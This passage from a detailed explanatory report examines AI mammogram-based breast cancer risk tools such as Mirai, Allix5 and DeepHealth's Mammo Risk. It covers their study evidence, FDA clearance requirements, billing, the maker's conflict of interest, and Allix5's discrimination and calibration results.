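| Swedish exams, years 1 to 7 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Swedish exams, years 2 to 7 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

On the Dutch exams, the single-exam model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when Wang and colleagues removed the first year's cancers. Much of its apparent ability to predict cancer over five years came from recognising cancers that doctors would soon find anyway. This drop may be different in ordinary screening, because about half of the Dutch exams came from women who had already had breast cancer. Allix5's AUC also falls when researchers remove current cancers.

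Both models still did better than guessing on the later cancers. Some of those may have been slow-growing tumours that were already present, but MTP-BCR's AUC was 0.72 even for only the cancers diagnosed in the fourth and fifth years. Hidden tumours alone seem unlikely to explain that result.

### Patterns in the rest of the breast

In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated which patterns matter when no tumour is visible by examining the features that Mirai extracts from an image. They used 72,268 2D exams of 47,174 patients at NYU Langone Health in New York, and excluded exams with a visible cancer from the test data.

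The researchers cut each mammogram into small squares and ran every square through Mirai's image encoder. A computer then grouped squares with similar features, without being told what to look for. For each mammogram, the researchers calculated how much of the breast belonged to each group, and fitted a simple formula linking these shares to five-year cancer risk. They then looked at the squares in the groups that raised the risk most.

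Some squares showed dense patches of glandular tissue, and others showed streaky connective tissue or scattered calcium specks that did not form a suspicious cluster. On average, the squares linked to higher risk had a more uneven texture than those linked to lower risk, but the difference was moderate and the two sets overlapped a great deal.

Two of the high-risk groups consisted mostly of biopsy clips and skin markers. A clip is a tiny piece of metal that a doctor leaves in the breast to mark the site of a biopsy. A technologist may stick a marker on the skin to show the position of a mole or scar. A woman with a clip has had something suspicious enough to biopsy, and an earlier biopsy is a known risk factor that the Gail model also uses. The software can therefore pick up part of her medical history from the clip, even though neither clips nor skin markers cause cancer.

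Such a shortcut can improve predictions at one hospital and make them worse at another. For instance, if a clinic puts skin markers on every mole, its patients could get higher scores than they should. The shortcut also means that a score "from the image alone" may partly reflect what the doctor already knows from the woman's records.

Density and age explain some of the other patterns. The share of high-risk squares rose with each density category, and patients whose mammograms contained mostly high-risk patterns were older on average (59.2 years) than those with mostly low-risk ones (56.3). Jia and colleagues conclude that local tissue patterns add information beyond overall density. That is plausible, but they don't report the obvious test, a comparison of women with the same density. Their method also bypasses the later layers of Mirai, so it shows which patterns the encoder can distinguish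 but not how much each one changes a woman's Mirai score.

### How scores change before a diagnosis

A series of mammograms could help to distinguish a tumour from a woman's susceptibility to cancer, because a tumour grows while susceptibility probably changes more slowly. In RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores over Time* (2026), Lehman and colleagues applied Mirai to 158,807 2D mammograms of 54,014 American women. They looked back from each woman's last exam in the study to up to six earlier ones. For the 817 women with cancer, the last exam was in the year before diagnosis.

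Five to six years before their last exam, these women had a median five-year risk score of 2.1. The median rose gradually at first, then much more steeply in the last two years, reaching 6.6 at the last exam. Among the 53,197 women without cancer, it stayed between 1.8 and 2.2.

Lehman said the findings were evidence of signals "invisible to the human eye". Such signals can't fully explain the score of 6.6, because 83% of the cancers were found at screening, so in most cases a radiologist probably noticed the tumour on the last mammogram. One patient's scores rose from 2.0 in 2015 to 3.4 in 2019 and 3.6 in 2021, then jumped to 15.3 in 2022, when a new mass appeared on the image. The smaller rise before 2022 is more interesting because it came at least a year before the mass was visible.

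At the start of the six years, the median score of women who later developed cancer was 2.1. This was within the range of scores for women who stayed healthy, so a doctor could not have used the scores to pick out the future patients. The women with cancer also had fewer than three exams each on average, so the early and late medians come partly from different women.

Lehman, who runs Clairity, believes that a change in score is useful in itself. She told Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Shows Dynamic Changes of AI Risk Scores*, that two women with a risk of 1.6% differ if one was at 1.1% the year before and the other was already at 1.6%. She may be right, but her study looked back from known diagnoses. A doctor needs to know how many women whose score rises from 1.1% to 1.6% develop cancer, and how many rises are chance variation between one mammogram and the next.

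Chance variation could be a serious problem. RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) describes a Swedish study of three commercial detection programs, using 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 women. Individual women's scores varied from one screening to the next. When the cut-off was set to flag 10% of healthy women, the programs flagged at best 19.7% of future patients six years before diagnosis, 25.2% four years before and 39.3% two years before.

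The software flags about 20% of future patients, only twice the 10% rate among healthy women. If 100 of 10,000 women are diagnosed six years after their scan, it would flag about 20 of them and 990 of the others. An early flag also doesn't prove that the tumour was already there. To show that, researchers would need to check whether the software had marked the place where the cancer later appeared.

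### Whether earlier exams improve a prediction

Models that use several exams at once can learn which changes matter. MTP-BCR had a higher AUC than the single-exam model in every row of the table, but the Dutch comparison exaggerates the value of earlier exams because MTP-BCR also used medical records, including family history and details of any previous cancer. When Wang and colleagues gave it only images, its ten-year C-index fell from 0.82 to 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the single-exam model. The Swedish comparison is fairer because the data contained no such records. MTP-BCR still did better there, by 0.06 for cancers after the first year.

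*The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms*, in contrast, found almost no benefit from adding earlier exams. The study used 2D exams of 26,760 American women who had each attended screening at least five times. The current exam alone gave an AUC of 0.767. Adding three earlier exams gave 0.770, and adding a fourth lowered it to 0.764. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance, because the test included only 2,673 women, few of them with cancer, and the uncertainty ranges run from about 0.70 to 0.83.

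The two studies tested different things. For women with cancer, LongiMam's "current" exam was the one that showed the suspicious spot and led to the biopsy. Earlier images can add little when the tumour is already visible. Wang and colleagues found something similar in the Swedish data, where MTP-BCR's one-year AUC was 0.88 and the single-exam model's was 0.86. The gap was wider over seven years, which suggests that earlier exams help more with predicting cancers further in the future.

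When the LongiMam researchers removed the current exam and used only earlier ones that radiologists had passed as normal, which is closer to what a risk tool has to do, the best AUC was 0.674. When the model used three earlier exams, it did better in women whose density category had changed between exams (AUC 0.813) than in the others (0.701). The researchers think this suggests that it learned from the change. But they don't report how well the model did with the current exam alone in the same two groups, so cancers may have been easier to recognise in the women whose density had changed.

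All these studies used 2D images. Researchers at NYU Langone have since found that a series of 3D mammograms predicted five-year risk better than a single one, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI-Assisted Imaging Tool Could Help Tailor Breast Cancer Screening* (2026).

### How far to trust a heatmap

A heatmap is a coloured layer over the mammogram that shows which areas influenced the score most. One common method, Grad-CAM, calculates how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each of the network's features, then colours the places where the influential features have high values. A doctor might hope to use the heatmap to learn the reason for a score. A small bright area would suggest a hidden tumour, and diffuse colour a risk spread through the tissue.

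Some evidence supports this idea. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model trained on signs of cancer produced sharp spots at the tumour, while a model trained on underlying risk responded to broad areas of the breast. They also show heatmaps for one of their own patients, who attended ten screenings between 2005 and 2015. The highlighted areas stayed in roughly the same place and matched the site of the cancer shortly before diagnosis.

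But one well-chosen patient can't show how often heatmaps are right, and Wang and colleagues call this work preliminary. A proper test would use many women, including healthy ones with high scores, and check how often the highlighted area later contained a cancer. Wang and colleagues also want a study of whether heatmaps help radiologists.

Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the software found something, not what it found or why that raises the risk. If a dense patch is bright, the software could have responded to the density, to a faint mass inside it or to a nearby clip. A bright spot may also lead a radiologist to order a biopsy of healthy tissue, or the lack of one may wrongly reassure them.

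Another approach is to train a separate model for each reason. Strand's group trained its "cancer signs" model on images of the affected breast from the year before diagnosis. For "underlying risk", the group used images of the other breast, along with images of the affected breast from at least a year before diagnosis. The other breast shares the woman's general susceptibility but usually doesn't contain the tumour. For "masking", five radiologists graded more than 10,000 mammograms by how easily a cancer could hide in them.

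Three separate scores would tell a doctor more than a single percentage, but they would not be a diagnosis, because an image taken a year or more before diagnosis may already show a small tumour, and the "underlying risk" model could have learned to recognise it.

### What is known about Mammo Risk

DeepHealth has not said publicly whether Mammo Risk uses earlier exams. RadNet says the forecast is based on "a 3D mammogram", which suggests a single exam, while Imaging Technology News mentions "existing completed mammogram images", which could include older ones. *DeepHealth Expands Breast Suite with New FDA-Cleared AI Capabilities* (Axente, 2026) announced that the FDA had cleared the company's detection software, Mammo Dx, to compare exams, but that clearance doesn't extend to Mammo Risk.

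According to the same announcement, Mammo Dx used to be called ProFound Pro, which may be a clue to Mammo Risk's origins. Strand mentions a ProFound risk model that was based on the KARMA research and had a five-year AUC of 0.65 in the comparison by Arasu and colleagues. Axente describes a DeepHealth risk assessment function that, in June 2026, was available in Europe but not cleared in the United States. If Mammo Risk comes from the ProFound line, masses and calcium specks may strongly influence its scores. No public source confirms the connection, and DeepHealth has not published heatmaps, separate scores for hidden tumours and lasting risk, or results with early cancers removed.

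## What FDA clearance requires, and how the test may be paid for

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in class I, most imaging software is in class II, and implanted pacemakers are in class III, which gets the strictest review. By law, a new kind of device starts in class III even if its risks are modest. The De Novo route lets a company ask the FDA to put the device in class I or II instead.

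The FDA received Clairity's request for Allix5 on 6 September 2024 and granted it on 30 May 2025. In its order to Clairity, the FDA (2025) put Allix5 in class II and created a new category, the "radiological software device to predict future breast cancer risk". The category is listed in the federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.8500 and in the FDA's databases under the product code SEZ.

Later tools can join the category through the 510(k) process if their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. A device that came through De Novo can serve as a predicate (Pharmacy Times, 2025). The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology can differ if the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness and the company shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

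A tool for 3D mammograms could plausibly pass this test with Allix5 as its predicate. Both would estimate future breast cancer risk, and the main questions about both would be how well they rank women by risk and whether their percentages are accurate. The company would have to answer them with data from 3D exams. The FDA's definition could include such a tool because it covers images from any breast imaging method and doesn't specify how many years the forecast must cover.

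It isn't public whether Mammo Risk took this path. Neither Hall nor Yesil names its predicate or product code. Allix5 is the most likely predicate, because it is the only device listed in *FDA Product Code SEZ*, and software that detects cancer has a different intended use. The FDA normally names the predicate in its summary of a 510(k) decision, so this should become clear when it publishes the record for Mammo Risk.

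Every device in this category must meet requirements that the FDA calls "special controls," which include tests on patient data. Many other devices get 510(k) clearance without such tests. If Mammo Risk belongs to this category, DeepHealth had to meet the same requirements as Clairity.

### The evidence a company must provide

The FDA based the special controls on a list of possible harms. A score that is too high can lead to unnecessary scans or preventive treatment, and one that is too low can cause a woman to miss scans or treatment she needs. Scores may also vary with the machine or its settings. Doctors may rely too heavily on the score, and a woman with a low score may think her risk is negligible and skip her regular mammograms.

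To guard against these harms, a company has to test its software on real mammograms from women whose outcomes it knows. It must write down its goals, sample size and statistical methods in advance, so that it can't try several measures of accuracy and report the most flattering one. The goals must be clinically justified, but the FDA set no minimum AUC for the category, so a tool can meet its goal without ranking women very well. Clairity's goal was 0.64, according to Innolitics, only a little above the Gail model's typical 0.6 or so.

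The test images must be separate from those used to develop the software, and they must represent the patients and clinics it is meant for. Both sets of images can come from the same sites. The software may then do better in the test than it would elsewhere, even if the women are different, because the machines and staff are the same. Yesil describes Mammo Risk's validation study as independent but does not say whether any of its 10 sites belong to RadNet or also supplied training images.

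A company must also justify how it decided which women developed cancer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 women develop it within five years, but 4 of them move away and are diagnosed at another hospital. A company that counts those 4 as healthy will record 16 cancers, so a tool that correctly predicted 20 will appear to predict 25% too many. If the company lowers the tool's percentages to match, they will be too low for everyone. The statistical analysis has to allow for women whose follow-up ends early and for cancers that began before follow-up started.

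The company must report both discrimination and calibration, and calibration must hold across the whole range of risks. It must also break the results down by clinic, demographic group and type of machine. The breakdown by machine is especially important for Mammo Risk, which works with machines from several makers. But a breakdown is informative only if each group is large enough. If 500 women in the study were scanned on one maker's machines and their average risk is 2%, about 10 of them should develop cancer. Chance alone could easily make the number anything from 4 to 17, so a tool whose predictions were 50% too high for those machines might still seem accurate.

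The company also has to show that the score is reproducible when the equipment, its settings or the position of the breast changes. For example, a woman might score 2.9% one day and 3.1% the next because the technologist placed her breast slightly differently. That difference would matter at a clinic that offers extra scans to women who score above 3%. The software also has to check that the images are good enough to analyse.

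### What the label must contain

Many of these results must appear in the device's label, which includes the instructions and technical information that come with the software. The label must state which images the software accepts, how accurate it was overall and in each subgroup, and how reproducible its scores are. It must also name any groups for whom the software may not work well or has not been validated. For Allix5, these groups include women with breast implants, in whom Clairity's study did not show it was effective.

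If Mammo Risk is in the same category, its label should include the accuracy figures missing from the public reports. A clinic can ask DeepHealth for them before buying the software, but a patient probably won't see the label unless her clinic shares it. All devices in the category are prescription devices, so a health professional has to order the score, even if the patient asked for it.

### Monitoring after the sale

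A tool can become less accurate after its original test, for instance because a manufacturer changes how its machines process images or a clinic starts to serve different patients. The FDA therefore requires each company to have a plan for monitoring its tool in real use, finding the causes of any change and telling users how well it currently performs. The label must summarize these newer results.

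If a woman gets her first Mammo Risk score in January 2027, nobody can fully check the three-year forecast before January 2030 or the five-year forecast before January 2032. A company can look for warning signs sooner. Suppose a clinic's average five-year score rises from 1.8% to 2.4% in the month after it upgrades its mammography machines. The patients' real risk is unlikely to have changed so quickly, so the upgrade is probably the cause.

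The FDA's order requires companies to give the monitoring results to users of the software, but it does not require them to publish the underlying data, so outside researchers may be unable to check the results.

### Limits on how companies can market the score

A company can't market software in this category for detecting or diagnosing cancer, informing its treatment or guiding the reading of the mammogram. Clairity instructs doctors to consider the Allix5 score only after the radiologist has finished reading the images.

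This order keeps the score from influencing the radiologist's reading. A radiologist who already knew that a woman had a high score might call her back for a harmless shadow, while a low score might make a small tumour seem less worrying. Tests of risk tools measure how well they predict cancer over several years, not how they would affect a radiologist's decisions. The FDA has a separate category, under regulation 892.2090, for software that marks and assesses suspicious areas. A company that wanted to sell its risk tool for that purpose would need a new clearance.

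The ban on informing treatment applies to women who already have cancer. For example, a company can't promote the score as a way to choose between two operations. Doctors can still consider the score when deciding on extra screening or preventive drugs for a healthy woman. The FDA clearly expected them to, since its list of possible harms includes women receiving too much or too little of either. The agency also requires a warning that doctors should consider other clinical information, and it authorised Allix5 on the condition that the score is never the only basis for a decision.

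The distinction is awkward when a high score reflects a hidden tumour, because the company can't present the score as a sign of one. A doctor can still order an MRI because the woman's future risk is high, and the MRI may find the tumour.

These limits apply to what companies claim about their products. The FDA does not generally regulate how doctors use a device once it is on the market, so a radiologist could still look at a mammogram again after seeing a high score.

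### Why clearance does not show that a tool saves lives

The special controls don't require a company to show that the score helps women live longer. A company can meet them by running its software on old mammograms and comparing the predictions with which women later developed breast cancer. Clairity's main study did this. The women's doctors never saw the scores, so the scores could not have affected anyone's care.

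For a score to prevent a death, the doctor has to act on it, the woman has to accept the extra scan or preventive treatment, and that step has to stop a cancer or find it earlier than the next mammogram would have. Finding a cancer earlier also has to change the outcome, which it won't if the cancer would still be curable a year later or, in a few cases, is fatal even when found early. Yesil similarly writes in the article on Mammo Risk that a high score matters only if it changes how doctors manage the patient.

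The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned women to screening with or without the score and then counted deaths from breast cancer. If using the score reduced breast cancer deaths within ten years from 20 to 18 per 10,000 women, the trial would need around 745,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial could be smaller if it included only women with high scores or counted advanced cancers instead of deaths, but it would still take years.

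It is therefore understandable that the FDA accepts evidence of accurate prediction for a tool with moderate risks. But a patient can conclude much less from the clearance of a risk score than from the approval of a cancer drug whose maker had shown longer survival in a trial.

### Other tools in or near the category

The closest known competitor is Lunit INSIGHT Risk, which also estimates five-year risk from a mammogram. It began as the tool from Washington University in St. Louis. The tool's developers founded Prognosia to bring it to market, and Lunit, which sells AI for cancer care, later acquired the technology.

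According to Axis Imaging News, Lunit has submitted a 510(k) application and expected possible clearance in 2026. Lunit also took part in an FDA programme that gives companies more frequent contact with the agency during development and review. Neither the programme nor the tool's Breakthrough Device designation guarantees clearance. There is no public sign of a decision yet.

Lunit's INSIGHT Risk can use synthetic 2D images as well as direct ones. DeepHealth called Mammo Risk the first cleared tool for 3D mammography, which suggests that the FDA had not already cleared INSIGHT Risk for synthetic images. This is only indirect evidence about Lunit's application, because DeepHealth might not count a synthetic 2D image as 3D mammography.

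Lunit also says its percentages are calibrated to SEER, the US government's cancer registry programme. This should make them about right for American women on average, though not necessarily at every clinic.

Another company, ScreenPoint Medical, announced a risk tool called TRI5 five days after DeepHealth's announcement (*ScreenPoint Expands Breast AI Ecosystem with TRI5 Risk Assessment and MammoCloud*, 2026). It did so at the annual RSNA meeting in Chicago, where companies also show products that aren't yet for sale in the United States. TRI5's FDA status still needs to be confirmed.

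| Tool | Company | Images | FDA status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allix5 (Clairity Breast) | Clairity | Direct 2D, from two Hologic models | Authorised in May 2025 |
| Mammo Risk | DeepHealth | 3D, including combined 3D and 2D exams | Clearance announced in November 2026 |
| Lunit INSIGHT Risk | Lunit | Direct or synthetic 2D | 510(k) submitted, no known decision |
| TRI5 | ScreenPoint Medical | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

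### A billing code without a guaranteed payment

FDA clearance allows a company to sell its device but does not require any insurer to pay for it. American clinics bill insurers using CPT codes, which identify medical services and are maintained by the American Medical Association. Established services have Category I codes, while Category III codes are temporary ones for new technologies.

The association has created a Category III code for image-based breast cancer risk assessment, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The code is meant to track how often clinics use such tools and to help collect evidence for later payment decisions, Imaging Technology News reports. It covers a type of service, so it is not an endorsement of Mammo Risk or any other product.

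Without a specific code, a clinic would have to bill the score under a general code for unlisted services, making it hard to count how many women had a score. With the code, researchers can search insurance claims for these women and see how many went on to have an MRI, a biopsy or cancer treatment. Insurers can still refuse to pay, and Category III codes generally have no standard Medicare fee for doctors. These codes normally expire after five years unless the association extends them or moves the service to Category I, which requires widespread use and published evidence that the service works.

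Early figures may also underestimate how many women have scores, especially if most of them pay out of pocket. When a woman pays the clinic herself, the clinic may never send a claim to her insurer, and her score will then be missing from the data.

Software that measures breast density adds to a clinic's costs, and insurers do not pay for it separately, according to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*. Clinics have to cover the cost in some other way. They could do the same for risk scores and include them with every mammogram, or they could charge women for them. Most insured American women pay nothing for a screening mammogram, so even a small fee might deter some of them. The women with scores would then tend to be wealthier, and data about them might not apply to other women.

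### Prices and availability

Little public information is available about what women currently pay. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave its first Clairity Breast score in early 2026. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* says women can ask for one at a routine mammogram at the center's Chestnut Hill site or through their doctor, but it gives no price. The doctor reviews the result, and the woman can also choose to see a breast specialist.

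Hall's report on Mammo Risk doesn't give a price or a launch date. A woman offered a score may want to ask what it costs and whether her insurance would cover any scans that follow a high result, since an MRI might cost her far more than the score.

RadNet will probably introduce Mammo Risk in its own centres, judging by what it has done with other DeepHealth products. DeepHealth's breast ultrasound software went on sale as soon as the company announced its clearance, and the company expected to have it across RadNet's network by the end of the year, according to AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth lands FDA nod for breast ultrasound AI software*. DeepHealth announced a similar plan for its tool that flags calcium in breast arteries, but no such plan for Mammo Risk is known yet.

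### RadNet as both maker and seller

If RadNet introduces Mammo Risk in its centres, it can charge for the scores, and it may also earn money from women with high scores who return for an MRI or an ultrasound. DeepHealth can also sell the software to other clinics, which would bring RadNet further income.

*RadNet Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Byerly, 2026) reports that RadNet's digital health business, which includes DeepHealth, had revenue of $32.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Customers outside RadNet accounted for $21.4 million, so about a third came from RadNet itself. The figures cover all of the business's software, and no separate figure for breast products is available. RadNet as a whole had revenue of $638.3 million, most of it from imaging. If Mammo Risk brings in many extra scans, they could be worth more to RadNet than the software.

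This creates a conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that RadNet has acted on it. If the FDA's special controls apply, DeepHealth can't raise everyone's score, because the percentages have to match real cancer rates. A centre has more freedom to choose the score at which it recommends another scan. If it recommended one at 2% instead of 3%, many more women would have scans even though the software was equally accurate. RadNet may have little reason to look for extra patients at the moment. Its chief executive, Howard Berger, said its challenge was adding enough capacity to meet demand, and he also mentioned growth in breast MRI.

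The company argues that owning both the software and the centres produces better evidence. Its earlier study of detection software took place in community imaging centres, "where most women get their mammograms", as co-author Gregory Sorensen said in a RadNet press release. Studies at university hospitals, by contrast, may include unusual patients and highly specialised radiologists. DeepHealth also said that using its artery calcium tool across RadNet's centres would provide "additional real-world validation".

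This argument has some merit. A risk tool needs years of follow-up, and many women return to the same centre for each mammogram. RadNet can compare their scores with the results of their later scans, whereas a company that sells only software has to get this information from its customers. RadNet's network is also large enough for it to study machines from different makers and groups of women who are rare at any one hospital.

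But RadNet lists centres in only 11 states, and their patients may differ from women elsewhere. Some women will also be diagnosed at hospitals outside the network, so RadNet would need cancer registry data to avoid counting them as cancer-free. RadNet controls the data and decides what to publish, so an analysis of the same women by outside researchers would be more convincing than its own.

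## How accurate the first authorised tool proved in its main study

Before the FDA authorised Allix5, Clairity tested it on 77,511 mammograms. The results show how one such tool performed, but they are not evidence about Mammo Risk, which is another company's software for a different kind of image. The FDA's summary of its Allix5 decision, which Innolitics reproduces in full, gives the method and results.

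### The women and their mammograms

Clairity used old mammograms from 44,112 women at five sites: a hospital in Atlanta, two clinics in the Fort Worth area of Texas, and two University of California clinics in and near Sacramento. None of these sites had supplied images for training.

Black women accounted for 37% of the exams, white women for 45% and Asian women for 7%. About 40% of the exams showed dense breasts. Every image came from one of two Hologic machine models, so the study can't show how Allix5 would perform on another maker's machines.

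A biopsy confirmed breast cancer within five years of 1,723 of the exams (2.2%). Because this is a count of exams, a woman who had three yearly mammograms before her diagnosis could appear in it three times. Researchers learn less from three exams of one woman than from one exam each of three women. The FDA doesn't report whether Clairity allowed for this when it calculated the margins of error. If Clairity didn't, the margins are somewhat too narrow.

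According to the FDA's table, Allix5 was trained on about 366,000 exams from 22 other sites. A machine-generated overview on Innolitics' page puts the figure at 485,746, while RSNA gives 421,499 mammograms from 27 facilities. Neither source explains the difference.

### Allowing for unknown dates

Allix5 predicts whether a woman will be diagnosed with or develop breast cancer within five years, but a biopsy shows only when doctors found a cancer, not when it began. If a woman has a normal mammogram in year four and a cancer diagnosis in year six, her cancer may have started before or after the five-year mark. Statisticians call this interval censoring, because they know only the interval in which something happened. The analysis also has to allow for women with less than five years of follow-up.

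Clairity therefore gave each exam a probability that the woman had developed cancer by year five. This was 1 if a biopsy confirmed cancer within five years, 0 if a mammogram or biopsy at least five years later found no cancer, and between 0 and 1 for all other exams.

These probabilities went into a time-dependent AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people by what happens to them within a set time. Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017), in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, describe several versions. Clairity used the one that compares everyone who has developed the disease by a given date with everyone who is still free of it:

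AUC(5) = the probability that woman A scores higher than woman B, given that A develops cancer within five years and B does not

A woman who develops cancer in year four counts as healthy in a three-year AUC and as a cancer case in a five-year AUC. Kamarudin and colleagues warn that ignoring people with incomplete follow-up can bias the result. Clairity included these women by counting each one partly in the cancer group and partly in the healthy group.

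Suppose Anna develops cancer and has a score of 3.0%, Carol stays healthy and has a score of 2.5%, and Beth has a score of 2.0% and a 0.25 probability of having developed cancer. Beth counts as a quarter of a cancer case and three-quarters of a healthy woman. Anna correctly outranks Carol (one full pair) and Beth's healthy share (0.75 of a pair). Beth's cancer share should outrank Carol but doesn't (0.25 of a pair). That makes 1.75 correct pairs out of 2, or an AUC of 0.875.

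The percentages have to be checked against an observed cancer rate, which is uncertain because of the same gaps in the data. Clairity estimated this rate with the Turnbull method, published in 1976 for events whose exact dates are unknown. The method starts with a guess about how cancers are spread over time and uses it to divide each woman's cancer into fractions across the years in which it could have begun. Adding up the fractions for each year gives a better guess, and the process repeats until the answer stops changing.

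The adjustment raises the cancer rate from a raw 2.2% to about 3.2%, the average of the Turnbull estimates. Allix5's predictions averaged about 3.0%, which is about a third above the raw rate and slightly below the adjusted one. The adjusted rate is the better guide because the raw rate counts every woman who stopped coming as cancer-free. But the adjustment assumes that the women who left had the same risk as similar women who stayed. If women who found a lump tended to go to another hospital, even the adjusted rate would be too low.

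### How well the scores ranked women

Allix5's five-year AUC was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 0.69 to 0.72. This met Clairity's goal of having the whole interval above 0.64.

But this result includes current cancers, which Clairity defined as those confirmed by biopsy within 90 days of a mammogram that the radiologist had not read as normal. These cancers followed 439 exams, about a quarter of all exams followed by cancer. Without those exams, the AUC fell to 0.66, but its interval of 0.66 to 0.68 was still above the goal.

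The lower figure is more relevant for most patients. By the time a doctor considers the score, the radiologist has read the mammogram and referred any woman with a suspicious spot for further tests, whatever her score. The FDA also considers a wrong score more harmful for women without a current cancer, since it can affect whether they have extra scans or preventive drugs.

Even the 0.66 probably includes some tumours that were already present, because Clairity's definition of a current cancer leaves out any that the radiologist missed. The single-exam model that Wang and colleagues tested ranked women much less accurately once they removed all cancers from the first year. The FDA's summary has no such result for Allix5, so it is unclear how well the tool predicts cancers that appear several years later.

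Among 10,000 women without a current cancer who had the same scores and cancer rates as those in the study, about 258 would develop cancer within five years. The 1,000 women with the highest scores would account for 57 of these cases, about twice as many as a random 1,000 would, but most cases would occur outside this group. The 5,000 women with the lowest scores would account for 70, more than a quarter of the total.

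Clairity has since reported a higher AUC of 0.72, from more than 120,000 mammograms at 10 American health systems. The source is a company announcement, Imaging Technology News' *Clairity to Present AI Research in Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (2025). It is unclear from the announcement whether the study included current cancers, and so whether 0.72 should be compared with 0.70 or 0.66.

### Is 0.64 a fair goal?

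The goal, an AUC of 0.64, came from published studies of traditional risk models. One of them tested several models on 35,921 mostly white women at a Massachusetts hospital. Gail reports in *Choosing Breast Cancer Risk Models* that the AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.64. His own model had 0.64, and Tyrer-Cuzick had 0.61 without breast density and 0.62 with it. By this standard, the goal was reasonably demanding.

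However, an AUC depends on who is in the study as well as on the model. Gail discusses harmful BRCA1 and BRCA2 gene variants, which greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. A model based only on whether a woman carried such a variant would have an AUC above 0.7 in a study of high-risk families, where about 7% of the women were carriers. In the general population, where about 0.3% are carriers, its AUC would be 0.53.

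Clairity's study didn't test a traditional model on the same women, so it can't show that Allix5 is more accurate than one. The FDA still calls Allix5's AUC of 0.70 "superior" and counts it as a benefit over traditional models. Including current cancers also gives Allix5 an unfair advantage, because a questionnaire can't detect a visible tumour. An AUC of 0.66 is only slightly above the goal of 0.64.

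Other evidence suggests that the real advantage is larger. Older women have more breast cancer, so a model can rank women fairly well by age alone. *Performance of general-population breast cancer risk prediction models in an international consortium* (Brantley, Ahearn and colleagues, 2026) tested five traditional models on almost 1.6 million women and found age-adjusted AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.58. Allix5's AUC, excluding current cancers, was 0.64 or 0.65 within each of three age groups. The comparison is rough, because the women were different and ages still vary within each group, but it suggests that Allix5's predictions reflect a good deal more than age.

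*Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model* (Arasu et al., 2023) also compared AI programs with the BCSC model, a traditional model that uses a woman's age, race, breast density, family history and earlier biopsies. On mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, all the programs did better than the BCSC model. Combining them with it raised their AUCs slightly, from 0.63–0.67 to 0.66–0.68. The study didn't include Allix5, but the result makes it plausible that Allix5 would also beat such a model, and that it would do better still with some questions about risk factors added.

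The best questionnaires may be harder to beat. Gail estimated that the latest version of BOADICEA, a model that combines family history with breast density and many common gene variants, would have an AUC near 0.7 in the general population. Unlike Allix5, which needs only the mammogram, it requires a genetic test. Gail thinks models with modest AUCs are useful for advising women about their risk, but that deciding who can safely skip screening requires models with higher AUCs.

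### Whether the percentages were right

To test calibration, Clairity sorted the exams by predicted risk and divided them into ten equal groups. It then compared each group's average prediction with the Turnbull estimate of how many women developed cancer.

| Group, from lowest to highest score | Predicted, all exams | Observed, all exams | Predicted, no current cancers | Observed, no current cancers |
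|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| 2 | 1.14% | 1.19% | 1.14% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 1.41% | 1.32% | 1.41% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 1.68% | 1.85% | 1.68% | 1.80% |
| 5 | 1.99% | 2.54% | 1.99% | 2.34% |
| 6 | 2.33% | 2.72% | 2.32% | 2.37% |
| 7 | 2.91% | 3.20% | 2.89% | 2.74% |
| 8 | 3.63% | 4.31% | 3.61% | 3.75% |
| 9 | 4.48% | 4.94% | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| 10 | 9.05% | 9.19% | 8.65% | 5.73% |

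With all exams included, the predictions are close to the observed cancer rates in every group. With current cancers excluded, they are still close in the lower nine groups, but in the top group Allix5 predicted a risk of 8.65%, about 50% higher than the observed rate of 5.73%.

When current cancers are removed, more than half of the drop in observed cancers comes from the top group. Allix5 gave many of the women with these cancers high scores, presumably because their tumours were visible on the images. This explains why the high percentages are right for a group that includes such women, but too high for the women who remain once the radiologist has found the tumours.

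Clairity used a modified form of the Greenwood-Nam-D'Agostino (GND) test to decide whether the differences were acceptable. Demler, Paynter and Cook (2018), in *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data*, give the standard formula:

GND = the sum over all groups of (observed rate − predicted rate)² / variance of the observed rate

Dividing by the variance gives less weight to a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ten groups, a perfectly calibrated tool's total would be around 10 and would exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. Allix5's total was 21.7 for all exams, so it was not perfectly calibrated. But this standard is very strict, because in a study this large even differences too small to matter to a patient can raise the total above 18.3.

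The modified test instead checks whether the errors are small enough. Clairity set a tolerance for each group in advance and calculated what the total would be if every group were exactly at its limit. For all exams, that total was about 131, far above the actual 21.7, so Allix5 passed easily. With current cancers excluded, the actual total rose to 95.3. The passing limit was just under 100, so Allix5 passed again, but narrowly.

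About 83 of those 95 points come from the top group alone. The test adds up the errors across all ten groups, so small errors in nine of them can make up for a large one in the tenth. Passing it therefore doesn't mean the percentages are accurate for women with high scores. The FDA recognised this and required a warning, in both the label and the software's output, that scores above 5% need caution. According to the label, the highest scores, particularly those above 10%, may greatly overestimate the risk.

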